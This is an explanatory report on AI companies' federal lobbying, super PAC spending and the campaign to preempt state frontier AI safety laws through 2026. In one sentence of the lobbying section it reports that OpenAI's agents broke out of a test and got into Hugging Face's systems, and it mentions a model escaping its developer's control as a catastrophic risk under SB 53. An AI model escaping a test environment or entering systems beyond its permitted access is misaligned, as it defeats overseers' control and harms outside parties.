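# AI industry lobbying and super PAC spending against state AI safety laws

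## How money reaches AI policy in the United States

Since 2025 artificial intelligence companies, their executives and their investors have spent heavily on lobbying and elections in the United States. Much of the money concerns whether states may write safety rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable and costly AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Ahead of the November 2026 elections Scripps News counted $125 million in backing for Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation and whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, a group that wants more government oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Both sides therefore receive industry money, through much the same legal channels.

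### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for and address catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, because a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escapes its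 developer's control.

The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. Both sides now spend many times that amount on the politics of these laws, so the opponents are probably not worried about the fines.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, after a round of amendments, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows a $3 million penalty for each repeat violation. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law at the developers' expense.

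Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It has the same core and the 72-hour deadline, but from January 1, 2028 it also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the result. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), which is a narrower job than checking whether a model is safe.

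Unlike the other laws, Colorado's AI Act dealt with automated decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, and had little to do with catastrophe. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care, and it would have required yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The legislature passed it in 2024, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, weeks before the original was due to start. The new statute gives consumers notice, a right to correct wrong data and a right to human review after an adverse decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It should start on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's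 client note *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### Why states regulate AI, and how federal law could override them

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, so state legislators stepped in. When California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he argued that the state should shape policy beyond its borders, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

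A few states' laws can shape AI development nationwide because developers do not build a separate model for each state. Illinois lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states' laws already amount to a national standard in practice.

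President Trump argued against this arrangement in his executive order of December 11, 2025, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", so that companies do not face "50 discordant State ones" (quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Levi and colleagues also see an emerging patchwork. That seems a fair description of AI law in general, and Colorado is a decent example. The complaint is weaker for frontier safety, because the three laws share a computing threshold, a revenue threshold and very nearly a definition of catastrophic risk. The differences a compliance department would notice are the reporting deadline, some extra paperwork and the Illinois audit.

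Federal law beats state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also clear the states out of a whole subject on purpose. Lawyers call this preemption. SB 53 concedes the point in its own text: it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. (The California legislature used the same power downwards. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule from 2025 onwards on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.)

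How much of the state laws would survive depends on the form of preemption. If Congress required developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and barred states from regulating the subject, all three frontier laws would be preempted, and the Illinois audit requirement would end with no federal replacement. Under floor preemption, the federal rule would be a minimum that displaces weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in force, so the 72-hour deadline would replace California's 15-day deadline, but the Illinois audit requirement would remain. A moratorium would ban states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years, and it would not require a federal safety rule. A five-year moratorium starting in January 2027 would block the first four years of Illinois audits, and developers would not have to submit safety reports to anyone during the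 moratorium unless Congress separately required them.

California and New York may each designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's own. A developer who follows that designated rule also meets the state's reporting duty.

### The legal channels for political money

Companies may spend any amount on lobbying Congress and federal agencies, but the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires them to report it. Since January 2025, a company with in-house lobbyists must register once its lobbying costs pass $16,000 in a quarter, and an outside firm must register once a client pays it more than $3,500, according to guidance from the U.S. House of Representatives. Registered organisations file a lobbying report every quarter and a separate report on political contributions. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, by Congress's auditor, the GAO, lists the forms. The public learns about a quarter's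 lobbying roughly three weeks after the quarter ends.

The reports do not cover everyone who lobbies, though. According to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025), an individual counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least 20 per cent of their working time for a given employer or client over a three-month period. That is about thirteen working days, so a chief executive who spends two days meeting senators would fall well short.

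Giving to campaigns is more restricted. A company may not give its own money to federal candidates, parties or ordinary political action committees (PACs), according to Akin Gump's client guidance, *Before Contributing to a Super PAC This Election Season*. It may set up its own PAC, pay the running costs, and ask employees, executives and shareholders to contribute to it. Federal law limits each person's contribution to such a PAC to $5,000 a year, which keeps company PACs small compared with the spending described below.

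The very large sums go through super PACs, which exist because of two court rulings from early 2010. In one of them, *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on companies spending their own money for or against federal candidates, provided they act independently of the campaigns. An earlier decision had defended the ban by citing the "corrosive and distorting effects of immense aggregations of wealth". According to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign-finance law, the Court rejected that reasoning. It held that the government may not limit political speech because the speaker is rich, and that independent spending does not lead to corruption.

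Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to contributions. It held that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that only makes independent expenditures, so the contribution limits could not apply to such a group (FEC, 2010). A super PAC can therefore accept contributions of any size from a person or company and spend them on advertisements for or against named candidates. It may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, and it must disclose its donors, since both courts upheld disclosure.

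On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties spend in coordination with their own candidates. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the ruling rests on the premise that campaign-finance limits may target only *quid pro quo* corruption, meaning a contribution in exchange for an official act. Preventing undue influence without such an exchange no longer justifies a limit.

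Donors who want to stay anonymous can give to a nonprofit organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Such a group may do some election work, as long as that is not its main activity, and does not have to disclose its donors. It can also pass money, usually called dark money, to a super PAC, whose filings then list the nonprofit but not its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found nonprofits of this kind on both sides of the AI policy fight. Public First Action had moved at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors into its super PACs. Leading the Future named all its donors but funded a nonprofit, Build American AI, that keeps its donors private.

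These nonprofits can also buy issue ads, which praise or criticise a politician on a policy without telling viewers how to vote. Federal election law has a special disclosure rule for ads that merely name a candidate, but it applies only to ads on broadcast, cable or satellite in the 30 days before a primary or the 60 days before a general election. The rule never covers online ads, and it would not cover a television ad in February against a member of Congress whose primary is in June.

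Committees that spend on races for governor or state legislature register and report under state law. Each state has its own forms and deadlines, so anyone tracing one company's money across several states has to search each state's records separately.

### The ban on federal contractors

AI developers want government customers, but companies that sell to the federal government face a further limit on political spending. Under the FEC's *Federal government contractors* (2024), a federal contractor may not give to any candidate, party or political committee in a federal election. The ban also covers gifts to super PACs and independent expenditures. It starts when the government asks for bids or negotiations open, whichever is earlier, and lasts until the work is complete or the talks have ended.

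The ban on political contributions by federal contractors has wide exceptions. A contractor may still run a company PAC funded by its employees, and may give in state and local elections as far as federal law is concerned. Its officers, employees and shareholders may give as much of their own money as they like. Brockman and his wife give to Leading the Future in what Transformer reports as a "personal capacity", while OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. The FEC has also treated parent companies and subsidiaries as separate entities, as Taft's *Contractor Campaign Contributions Post-Citizens United* explains, so the part of a group that holds no federal contract can sometimes give. Perplexity, an AI search company and government contractor, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit Public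 First Action on the condition that the money not be used to "influence federal elections".

The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, says the FEC generally enforces the ban on political contributions by federal contractors, including gifts to super PACs, but does not search filings for violations and relies on outsiders to find and report them. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2015 in a case about individual contractors who wanted to give to candidates and parties. Pillsbury's *DC Circuit Upholds 44-Year-Old Ban* notes that the court did not rule on corporate contractors or on super PACs, where the AI money is. The law is therefore less settled than the ruling might suggest.

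### Four ways money could weaken electoral accountability

Electoral accountability is voters' power to reward or remove officials for how they treat an issue, here the regulation of frontier AI developers. It works only if voters can find out what an official did and the official expects to answer for it. Money can interfere in at least four ways, none of which requires the explicit bargain that the Supreme Court counts as corruption.

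The most obvious route is *selection*, in which money changes who wins elections. Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker who had backed AI regulation, lost a congressional primary after Think Big, an arm of Leading the Future, spent over $8 million against him. The loss alone does not prove that the money caused it. The Supreme Court also defended this kind of spending in *Citizens United* as more speech for voters to weigh. That defence is weaker when the ads are about something other than AI, because voters then help decide AI policy without knowing it.

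*Deterrence* works on people who already hold office. A legislator who has watched a colleague face months of hostile advertising may weaken a bill or never file it. This can happen even if the advertising changes no votes, and unspent money can have the same effect if politicians believe it could end a career. Scripps News found that tens of millions of dollars from AI interests were still available to spend before Election Day. Deterrence is very hard to measure because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to file.

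*Access* means being heard by the people who write the law while its details are still open. A governor can sign a popular AI safety bill without losing support from voters, while the bill's thresholds, deadlines and exemptions shift towards what the companies asked for. Some of this access is useful, because legislators need to learn from developers how models are trained and tested. It becomes a problem when only one side can afford to meet with lawmakers every week. Quarterly lobbying reports give only a partial record of who took part in these meetings.

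The last is *change of venue*, which means moving the decision to a body that voters watch less. Federal preemption is the clearest candidate, since it takes a question away from legislators in Sacramento, Albany and Springfield who have already voted on it. But moving a decision to Congress does not always make it harder for voters to follow. Many people who could not name their state senator follow national politics, and one federal law might be easier to judge than fifty state ones. The effect depends on how Congress decides, because voters can hold a member accountable for a recorded vote on a separate bill much more easily than for a clause deep inside a thousand-page spending package. Moving the decision to a court or to an agency's rulemaking can also weaken accountability, since the officials who decide may never stand for election.

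## Federal lobbying by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Four years ago OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia had no federal lobbyists, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The three companies reported spending $5.8 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, and each set its own quarterly record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

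Lobbying money mostly buys access, and the sums are small compared with election money. In the first nine months of 2026, the three companies spent about $14 million on federal lobbying, roughly a ninth of Leading the Future's $125 million in funding. Anthropic's contribution to Public First Action was about seven times what it spent on lobbying in those months.

### Companies whose main business is AI

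The table shows federal lobbying spending, in millions of dollars, by the three companies and by Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders help fund Leading the Future. For incomplete years, the growth rate assumes that spending continued at the same pace for the rest of the year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 | Growth, 2024 to 2025 | Growth, 2025 to 2026 |
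|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 3.0 | 3.75 | 70% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.1 | 5.64 | 330% | 143% |
| Nvidia | – | 0.64 | 4.9 | 4.70 | 666% | 28% |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 0.95 | 1.8 | 1.49 (January to June) | – | 66% | – |

The 2025 totals for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Its growth rates are consistent with the 2024 figures listed by PowerMap (2026), an unsigned website that is also the source for 2023. The 2023 figures are the least reliable. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) reports that the Financial Times put OpenAI's first-year spending at $380,000, while PowerMap lists $260,000. Both companies started from such small totals that their first growth rates (577 per cent for OpenAI, on PowerMap's numbers) are almost meaningless.

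Estimates for Nvidia differ more widely. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts its 2025 total at $4.9 million, while Infobae, drawing on an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives $6 million. POGO also counted $7.5 million for the three companies' record quarter, about 30 per cent more than the total from their own reports. Infobae attributes the discrepancy to accounting methods, but these can't fully explain it, because the same three filings can have only one total. POGO probably also included reports from outside lobbying firms, in which case it may have counted some fees twice.

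Different accounting methods make the companies' lobbying figures harder to compare. Nvidia uses a definition from the tax code, which can include state lobbying and appeals to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's definition, which excludes both.

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, its models became unavailable, and it had to negotiate with the government. OpenAI faced government delays to its newest model and also had a record quarter for lobbying spending. Some of this growth is therefore a response to federal decisions about particular products, and would probably have happened even if no state had passed a safety law.

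The money also pays for people with government experience. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed seven lobbyists, three of them new. One had been the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another had been a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026. OpenAI hired a former Trump adviser to lead its global energy policy, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

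Andreessen Horowitz stands out among investors for its lobbying spending. Alamalhodaei (2025), in *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*, found that the firm was narrowly outspending the venture capital industry's trade group. Sequoia Capital, another large venture firm, had reported only $120,000 by the same point in the year.

### Large technology companies

Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft spend far more on lobbying than the AI specialists, but they also did so before the AI boom. The next table compares lobbying spending in the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, in millions of dollars. The 2023 figures come from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), and the 2025 figures mostly from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

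| | Third quarter of 2023 | Third quarter of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.1 | 5.8 | +14% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 4.4 | +2% |
| Google | 3.0 | 3.6 | +20% |
| Microsoft | 2.3 | 2.0 | −13% |

Meta's total for the whole of 2025 was $26.29 million, by an Issue One count that Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* summarises. Its spending has since dipped slightly, from $13.8 million in the first half of 2025 to about $13.1 million in the first half of 2026. Even so, Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone, more than Anthropic spent in nine months. Google reported $3.57 million for that quarter and Microsoft $2.69 million, according to Axios. (Issue One counts $5.3 million for Google's parent, Alphabet, perhaps because it includes other subsidiaries.)

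These totals do not separate spending on AI from spending on other subjects. According to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025), Meta lobbied in the second quarter of 2025 on misinformation, radio spectrum, digital trade and children's safety as well as AI, and Amazon's subjects included satellites, music licensing and telehealth. A company that already has dozens of lobbyists can move them onto a new subject without spending more, so a flat total is poor evidence that it has little interest in AI law.

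Two newcomers, Anthropic and OpenAI, account for most of the recent growth. Issue One counted $41.8 million of federal lobbying by 11 technology companies and their main trade associations in the first half of 2026, about $3.7 million more than in the first half of 2025. Anthropic's spending rose by more than $2 million over that period and OpenAI's by about $1 million.

### What the filings name, and what they omit

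Companies must list the subjects they discussed with the government in their lobbying reports, but they vary widely in how much detail they give. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 discloses $890,000 of spending and lists artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy as subjects. It names no bill or state law and does not mention preemption.

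President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws in the same quarter. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (August 2025) had already described OpenAI, Meta and Google as pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The filing does not show whether OpenAI raised the subject with officials that autumn.

Anthropic gives much more detail. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 lists more than a dozen bills, on export controls, military uses of AI, children's online safety and the effects of AI on jobs, along with Pentagon procurement and funding for an Energy Department AI programme. But Anthropic also did not name preemption or state AI laws in that report or the first-quarter one. The nearest entry is "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which is broad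 enough to cover almost any AI bill.

When Congress considered a moratorium in 2025, OpenAI pushed for it and Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Neither position appears in these forms, which list the subjects a company lobbied on but not what it asked for.

OpenAI's lobbying topics became more specific in the third quarter of 2026. It listed cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, ways to oversee AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). The first two overlap with the state laws, since federal safety oversight could coexist with the states' rules or replace them. The change came after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and got into the systems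 of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Nvidia's filing for the same quarter covers 6G networks, quantum computing, competition policy, responsible AI design and export controls. Federal limits on exporting its best chips to China have cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in sales, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia mainly sells hardware to the companies that the state safety laws cover, so the rise in its lobbying spending from $640,000 to almost $5 million probably has little to do with the laws in California or New York.

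Adding up the spending in the first table would therefore overstate the effort against state safety laws. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning an industrial policy that supports the companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). The filings don't show how much was spent on each aim, but their long lists of chip, energy and defence matters suggest that industrial policy deserves as much attention as deterring regulation.

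### How many organisations lobby on AI

More than 1,000 companies, trade groups and nonprofits lobbied on AI in 2025, up from just over 300 in 2022. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted them for the consumer group Public Citizen in *Generative Influence* by searching House lobbying records for AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They also found 3,570 individual lobbyists who worked on AI, 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists. One mention in a year was enough to be included, so the figures are a better measure of how widely the subject has spread than of how many people work on it full time.

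Growth in the number of AI lobbyists slowed from 66 per cent in 2023 to 40 per cent in 2024 and 15 per cent in 2025, according to Public Citizen. The Financial Times counted more than 500 organisations lobbying on AI in the first half of 2025, about the same as a year earlier, according to PYMNTS. But outside lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI-related work in the last quarter of 2025, 38 per cent more than a year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. They earned almost $130 million from this work over the whole year, which excludes what companies spend on in-house lobbyists.

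Tanglis and O'Grady note that AI would have ranked fourth by number of lobbyists among the issue areas that the research group OpenSecrets tracks, behind the federal budget, taxes and health but ahead of defence and energy. The ranking overstates AI's position, since lobbyists formally declare the other areas, while a passing mention of AI was enough to be counted. The drug industry lobbies on health, but its trade association, PhRMA, also had 30 lobbyists who reported working on AI issues, two more than Nvidia.

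Specialist AI companies still spend less on lobbying than some long-established groups. AARP, which represents older Americans, spent $3.9 million in the third quarter of 2023, according to Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.64 million in their record quarter three years later.

### Trade associations and safety groups

Companies also lobby through trade associations, which can argue for an unpopular position without any one member having to defend it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses generally, had 91 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, the most of any organisation in Public Citizen's count. Among the technology groups, TechNet spent $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and NetChoice spent $60,000, according to Issue One. TechNet's spending was about 7 per cent of Meta's in the same quarter. Chamber of Progress, whose members include Andreessen Horowitz,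 Google, Apple and Amazon, also works against state AI rules and has a director for state governments.

The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that, more than nine-tenths, is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so it depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is a weak argument against the few that deal with frontier safety.

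Some companies that disagree about preemption belong to the same associations. OpenAI and Anthropic are both members of the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House in 2025. The two companies also founded the Frontier Model Forum with Google and Microsoft in 2023 to engage with governments on AI policy, though the forum said it did not plan to lobby.

Groups that want stricter rules have far fewer lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups made 82 per cent of AI lobbying hires in 2025, according to Public Citizen, which counts a lobbyist with several clients as several hires. Unions, universities and advocacy organisations made the rest. The 30 organisations with the most AI lobbyists all represented corporate interests, so no safety group can have had more than 28.

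Anthropic opposed the moratorium and now outspends OpenAI on lobbying. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore went too far in saying, as Infobae reported, that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. But Anthropic is also a frontier developer with contracts to win and export rules to negotiate, and it pays the same seven lobbyists to work on all these issues. Legislators who hear from Anthropic and OpenAI hear two views, both from inside the industry.

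### Company PACs, gifts and unpaid access

Anthropic set up a company PAC, AnthroPAC, on April 3, 2026. It will give to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). If 400 employees each gave the legal maximum of $5,000 a year, AnthroPAC would raise $2 million a year, slightly less than Anthropic spends on lobbying in a quarter. Meta has an older company PAC and publishes its contributions on its *Political engagement* web page.

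Lobbying totals do not include gifts to a president's favored projects. Meta gave $5 million towards President Trump's $600 million White House ballroom, and Apple, Nvidia, Google and Palantir also contributed, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). Meta's gift is nearly as much as it spends on lobbying in three months. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. There is no public evidence that either gift bought a decision on AI. A company hoping for goodwill would still have good reason to give, because the president can sign an executive order on state laws.

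The totals also omit most lobbying in state capitals. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reported, for example, that Anthropic registered in New York in July 2025. The totals generally leave out advertising aimed at the public and grants to universities or think tanks, as well as work before some regulators. Tanglis and O'Grady describe how a former chairman of the federal energy regulator runs a consulting firm that represents the Data Center Coalition in negotiations over the power grid. None of that work has to appear in a lobbying report.

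Some of the most valuable access may cost very little. Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen all sit on a White House advisory council on AI, according to Issue One. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), citing current and former aides, reported that top White House officials and senior Republican congressional staff regularly call Andreessen Horowitz before anyone else outside government when considering action on AI. The firm spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2024, about a third of what Meta spends in a typical quarter, which would place it near the bottom of a ranking by lobbying filings.

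## The campaign in Congress to override state AI laws

On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption have since tried to override state laws through a defence bill, an executive order, a package of children's safety laws and a bipartisan bill on frontier models. None of these had produced a federal statute by December 2026. The 2025 ban came with no federal safety rules, but the leading bill of late 2026 would impose duties on the largest developers that go beyond the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

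### The ten-year moratorium

The House wrote the moratorium into its version of the budget bill as a direct ban. The Senate Commerce Committee's text, released on June 5, 2025, instead made it a condition of federal funding, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). The funding was for broadband, and a state could in principle keep its AI laws by giving it up. Budget procedure probably explains the change. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. A condition on funding fits that rule more easily than a ban.

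Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort and argued that state regulation would hold back the AI market. OpenAI lobbied for the moratorium and Anthropic lobbied against it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes preemption, warned that the broad wording could override state laws on many kinds of algorithms without federal rules to replace them.

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that more than 260 state legislators objected, as did state attorneys general and privacy groups. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* adds that consumer advocates and some Republicans joined them. The state officials were probably the hardest for Republican senators to ignore, because they came from both parties and were defending laws their own legislatures had passed.

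The 99 to 1 vote exaggerates how many senators disliked preemption. Cruz had led the measure, yet only one senator voted to keep it. Its other supporters had evidently given up by then and saw little point in defending it in a bill their party badly wanted to pass. Republican leaders were promoting preemption again within five months.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Congress passes a defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), every year, and members often use it to carry unrelated measures. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders were looking for support to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the bill. President Trump endorsed the plan a day later and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal a poison pill. Jonathan Walter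 of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, said that the proposal had nothing to do with defence and that neither the Senate majority leader nor the House speaker had spoken up for it.

Congress passed the defence bill in December with rules on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, but without a provision overriding state AI laws. Members never had to vote separately on whether to override them.

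President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It relies on lawsuits, federal money and the powers of existing agencies:

- The attorney general was to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws and refer the worst to the task force.
- States with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money, namely the part left over for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies were to consider withholding their own grants.
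- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Federal Communications Commission were to look for ways in which federal rules might override state ones.

*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the administration would leave child safety laws alone. The executive order still drew objections from both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said such an order could not block states. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, accused the president of trying to enrich himself and his associates.

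DeSantis was right about the law. A president can direct federal agencies, but only Congress, a court or an agency using authority from Congress can displace a state statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each step the administration has taken.

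The agencies also moved slowly. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but in May the Commerce Department's list and the work of the two commissions were still stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On March 20, the White House published a four-page legislative framework asking Congress for the national standard that the order had called for. The framework was a set of recommendations with no legal force.

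On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement relies on *implied* preemption, in which a court finds that a state law conflicts with a federal scheme even though Congress never said it meant to displace state law. The statement would apply this reasoning to a law like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In any case, a policy statement is only the agency's opinion until a court agrees with it.

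The theory also seems a poor fit for frontier safety laws. The order's request to the FTC concerned state laws that interfere with "truthful outputs", meaning a model's answers to its users. SB 53 and similar laws require companies to publish plans and report accidents, and a company can do both without changing its model's answers.

### Preemption in exchange for child safety

By March 2026, House Republican leaders and the White House wanted to add preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. They hoped the package would attract votes from both parties.

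The offer had become more specific by June. According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026), the White House was negotiating with senators over a three-year block on state AI regulation in exchange for three online safety measures: the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act (which deals with unauthorised digital copies of people) and a federal age-verification requirement. Free speech groups objected to the online safety measures themselves.

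Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the work on the text. Her own AI bill would have restricted states less, preempting only state laws that conflicted with it and leaving room for stronger protections, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*.

Members who opposed preemption would have had to vote against such a package's online child safety provisions as well, while supporters could have campaigned on those provisions alone. Neither version had become law by December.

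### What the FRONTIER Act would do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a remarkable shift over the following months among Trump administration officials, who had dismissed national security risks from AI and had dealt with AI mainly by trying to preempt state laws.

On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office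 said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call found no difference in the text between federalizing a law and preempting it.

The draft met immediate resistance. Americans for Responsible Innovation was already running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use such a clause to get state laws struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

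Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills and rewrote the safety provisions over seven weeks. On July 23 they introduced those provisions as the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The act covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in California. It divides these companies into tiers, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

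| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit of compliance |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

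The federal verifier's job would be broader than the Illinois auditor's. A company could pass a compliance audit by following a weak safety plan, but the federal verifier would have to judge whether the plan reduces catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk.

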